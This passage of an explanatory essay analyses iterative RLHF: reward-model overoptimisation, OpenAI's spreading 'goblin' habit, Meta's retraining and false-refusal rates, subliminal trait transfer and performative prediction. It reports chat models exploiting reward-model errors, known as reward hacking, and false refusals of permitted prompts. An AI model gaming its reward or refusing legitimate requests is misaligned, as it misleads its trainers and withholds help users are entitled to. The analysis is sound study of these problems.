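Meta's chat model has about 170 times as many parameters as the one in this experiment, and Meta's reward model is at least 400 times as large as the experiment's. The amount of data may matter more than model size. Wolf and colleagues began with 1,000 comparisons, about half the number that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they did much better than chance. Wolf and colleagues' first reward model was therefore probably very weak, with plenty of room to improve.

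The plateau after three rounds may also partly reflect batch size. The second batch doubled the pooled data, but the fourth increased it by only a third. If the useful distance grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as in the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, the second batch allowed another 0.69 nats and the fourth only 0.29. A company that collects larger batches as its product grows might not see a plateau at the same point. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, because gains flattened in most settings, including some that kept the amount of data constant.

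The experiment also put continuing from the last model at an unusual disadvantage, because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001 and each run lasted the full 6,000 steps. A company that stopped at a good checkpoint would begin the next round from a less overoptimised model. The result is a strong reason not to build on an overoptimised version, but a weaker reason to restart after every successful release.

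In other ways the experiment was too easy. The gold model stayed fixed, and the instructions came from the same collection throughout. A company's annotators, users and product all change between rounds, so old comparisons may conflict with new ones. Meta's accuracy figures are reassuring, since adding new batches did not make its reward model less accurate on old ones. The benefit of pooling preference data is therefore the finding most likely to carry over to a product.

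### When retraining does not correct the reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about repeating the loop. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the chat model's replies will be used to train the next reward model. They argue that the chat model can exploit an error in the reward model and so produce data that reinforces the error, especially if the reward model is too simple to represent true quality.

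An invented example shows why the reward model's capacity matters. Suppose replies are best at 100 words, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each extra word. Trained on replies of around 50 words, it rewards length, and the chat model starts writing 200-word replies. Retrained on those, it penalises length, and the chat model goes back to 50. Fresh data alone will never bring the chat model to 100 words, because the reward model can't represent a score that peaks at a particular length.

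Gauthier and colleagues propose correcting each score for its likely effect on the next reward model. In their simplest setting, where the reward model learns true quality $U$ by minimising squared error, they add

$$-\gamma\,(r_\phi-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$$

to the score $r_\phi$ of each reply, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated replies lose points and underrated ones gain them. A company doesn't know $U$, so the practical version looks at how the score changed when the reward model was last refitted. If a joke's score fell from 3.0 to 2.2, the method deducts more, on the assumption that the joke is still overrated.

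In a small simulation, ordinary training approached the best result and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Giving the reward model more capacity also improved ordinary training substantially. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 iterations and compared results on 817 questions. The practical correction won 242 comparisons against ordinary training, lost 201 and tied 374. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. A version that used the judge's true preferences did better, with 440 wins and 256 losses, but a company would not have those preferences for every candidate reply.

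These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not that ordinary training had collapsed in the language model. Only the last part of that reward model was trainable, which limited its capacity. Capacity is less likely to be the main problem for Meta's reward model, which is much larger. The correction also suggests a simple check. Any company can score the same replies with its old and new reward models, then have people read the replies whose scores fell most to see what the old model had been overrating.

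### Meta's restarts and the claim of self-correction

Meta starts each version from Llama 3.1 70B and pools all its preference data, which is close to the most robust combination in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. They warn that restarting limits how much a model can gain, because it has to relearn earlier improvements. Meta gets around this by fine-tuning on high-scoring replies from its recent chat models, which quickly brings Llama close to the previous version. But those replies contain the previous version's habits as well as its improvements.

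Nie and colleagues say that the process corrects itself, with most faults disappearing within a few versions. Their best example is the rate at which characters broke their instructions, which fell from 26.6 per cent in V2 to 17.9 in V4, rose to 22.2 in V5, then fell to 13.7 in V6 and 5.8 in V8. False refusals of internal prompts peaked above 30 per cent around V5 and V6 and settled at about 20 by V15. False refusals on user traffic fell from over 20 per cent to under 5.

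Calling this "self-correcting" is generous, since annotators had marked the responses that broke character and Meta had collected new data to fix the replies to Hindi speakers. Nie and colleagues make the claim conditional on close monitoring and efficient fixes. Some recoveries may also be due to chance. Among a dozen measures tracked over 15 versions, a few will spike at random, and the next reading will usually be lower whatever the company does.

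Emoji use is a weaker example than it seems. Nie and colleagues cite its decline after V12, but they also report that the share of replies with emoji changed by 238.5 per cent between V1 and V15. The share must have more than tripled, because it can't fall by more than 100 per cent. The habit therefore persisted, though it may suit a social character.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors grew over several model releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI measured the increase while investigating complaints about an overfamiliar tone, but did not find it especially alarming. The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

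The investigation led to Nerdy, an optional personality instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

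That reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. This would happen if training had added about the same amount to the words' logits in every context. For a rare word, adding 1.1 to the logit roughly triples its probability, whether it started at one in 100 or one in 10,000.

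OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model used the word "goblin" more often. Some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to use the word. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

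OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It was released without Nerdy, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did when Nerdy was off. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against the words in Codex, its coding tool.

This case is clear evidence that a reward for one setting can change behaviour elsewhere. The evidence for the last part of the loop is weaker, because OpenAI does not say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused outputs and how much from the reward. Training two copies of the model, one with the creature examples and one without, would separate the two causes.

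The goblins also show why a habit can survive many rounds of ordinary testing. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, so a judge comparing single replies has little reason to reject it. The fault appears only when the same joke recurs across many conversations. No evaluation score fell and no training measure spiked. OpenAI had counted mentions of goblins by November 2025, but the count did not yet look serious enough to act on.

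### Why restarting does not remove a fault in the data

A simple calculation shows how a habit can survive when a company discards the old weights. Let $p_t$ be the share of version $t$'s replies that contain the habit. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of the next version's fine-tuning data comes from version $t$, and that selecting high-scoring replies multiplies the habit's share by $b$. If the habit appears in a share $p^*$ of the remaining data, and the new model reproduces its training data exactly, then

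$$p_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,p^* + \lambda b\,p_t.$$

The formula does not include the starting weights, so a fresh model that learns from the old model's replies picks up the habit again. The table shows the results when half of the data comes from the previous version, the habit initially appears in 2 per cent of replies, and 0.1 per cent of the other data contains it.

| Version | No selection for the habit, $b=1$ | Selection favours it, $b=2.5$ |
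|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.05% | 2.55% |
| 2 | 0.58% | 3.24% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 4.10% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 5.17% |

The habit settles at a fixed level when $\lambda b$ is below 1, but when $\lambda b$ is above 1 it keeps spreading until the formula no longer applies. Removing the faulty reward brings $b$ back towards 1, and the habit then fades over several versions.

The case without selection matches a result from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). Hardt proves that if each training set mixes fresh real text with the latest model's output in fixed proportions, the model's error shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ each round, so even a small constant share of real text is eventually enough. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting. An earlier proof, described in the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), required the amount of generated data to be small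 enough.

Keeping old generated text makes the recovery much slower. Suppose a company adds equal amounts of real and generated text each round. If it trains only on the latest additions, 6 per cent of the original error remains after four rounds. If it keeps everything, including an initial pool the size of one round's additions, 49 per cent remains, and reducing the error to a tenth of its original size takes about 126 rounds. Keeping all the real text added since the start but only the newest generated text works better, leaving less than 1 per cent after four rounds. Meta rebuilds its set of high-scoring replies for every version, so old generated replies drop out. To do the same, a company needs to record which model wrote each training example.

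Old comparisons are worth keeping even though old generated replies are not. Fine-tuning on a generated reply teaches the model to copy it, faults included. A comparison also records which reply was worse, so even a bad reply can be useful. But comparisons can still preserve a fault if it occurs in the better replies.

Hahm and colleagues tested this by training a chat model to write better replies when it used a particular word. The judge did not favour the word itself, but training with pooled comparisons and a restart each round still spread it to nearly every reply in the first three rounds. It spread more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth, because by then both replies in most new pairs contained the word and the comparisons no longer rewarded it. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

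Restarting in that experiment meant returning to a model that already had the habit, so the researchers also trained two ordinary models on the affected preference data. The share of replies with the word rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other, so the old data passed on the habit even when training started from new weights. The link between the word and quality was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open how often such links arise in normal training.

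Filtering out the offending words may not be enough to clean the data. A filter for goblins would miss the raccoons on OpenAI's list, and a filter for every animal would remove mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate. A model may also pick up a trait from another model's text that never mentions the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that a preference for an animal could pass through paraphrases of unrelated text, and even through text that expressed dislike of the animal, despite strict filtering.

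How much this matters for a company is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, a company that updates all its model's parameters faces less risk. Either way, the safer test of a cleaned dataset is to train a model on it and count how often the habit appears in that model's replies.

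### How a release changes its users

A release also changes who uses the product and what they write. Suppose a new version is better at romantic roleplay but worse at helping with homework. More people come for the roleplay and some students leave, so the next sample of traffic contains more roleplay. The company then collects more preferences about roleplay and trains the next version to be even better at it. The product can shift towards romance without anyone deciding that it should, even if each round's reward model was accurate for the conversations it was trained on.

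Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a framework for such effects. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, repeated retraining follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

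where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose its chance of heads is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50 per cent. Starting from a prediction of 50 per cent, retraining gives 60, then 62, then 62.4, and settles at 62.5, where the prediction equals the coin's actual chance of heads. A prediction of 66.7 per cent is too high, but it gives a slightly lower average squared error because it pushes the coin further towards heads and so makes it easier to predict. A system that predicts users' behaviour could similarly reduce its error by making users more predictable, which does not make the product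 better for them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues apply this to reward models. A stable reward model would come out the same if it were retrained on people's judgments of a chat model trained against it. But they point out that convergence is not guaranteed, because a slight change in the reward model can lead to a very different chat model.

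The KL penalty largely determines how much a change in the reward model's scores changes the chat model. For a fully optimised chat model, raising one reply's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds against another reply by $e^{0.001/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the penalty's weight. That factor is about 22,000 with Wolf and colleagues' weight of 0.0001, but only 1.01 with a weight of 0.1. A larger weight therefore makes the rounds more likely to settle, and it also reduces the risk of overoptimisation within each round.

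*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports a more general guarantee of stability, which holds for any online learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, however the model affects the data. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a product might be stable after losing everyone except the people who use it for romance.

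Hardt gives a more hopeful account of what retraining converges to. Suppose the outcome depends partly on a stable signal $f^*$, such as the quality of an item, and partly on the current prediction $f_t$. Each round then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two influences and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. If $\beta$ is between 0 and $1+\delta$, the predictions converge to a multiple of $f^*$ and so rank items correctly. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90 per cent on where a platform displays an item and 10 per cent on its quality, and retraining still ends up following quality. It does so slowly. Without a penalty, 43 per cent of the original error remains after eight rounds, the number of versions Meta released after its launch.

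The stable signal also may not be good. If people like flattery whichever model they use, that preference is part of the signal, and retraining will converge on it. The ranking can also be wrong if the model influences some outcomes more than others. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and there is no penalty. A topic with a stable appeal of 1.0 and a $\beta$ of 0.5 ends up with a prediction of 2.0. A topic with an appeal of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 0.8 ends up at 4.0, so the less appealing topic ranks higher.

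These results mostly describe data that respond only to the latest model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) considers responses that also depend on the population's current state, with some groups adapting faster than others. This is closer to a chat product. Heavy users may adjust to a new version within days, while a student who left in March may never learn that the homework answers improved in May. Restoring the old model would not immediately return the user population to its earlier state.

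Meta's option of sampling conversations to fixed targets can keep the mix of topics from drifting with each release. A company can also test on a fixed set of old prompts alongside recent ones. Neither measure brings back people who stopped using the product, and an A/B test can't measure their preferences because it includes only current users.
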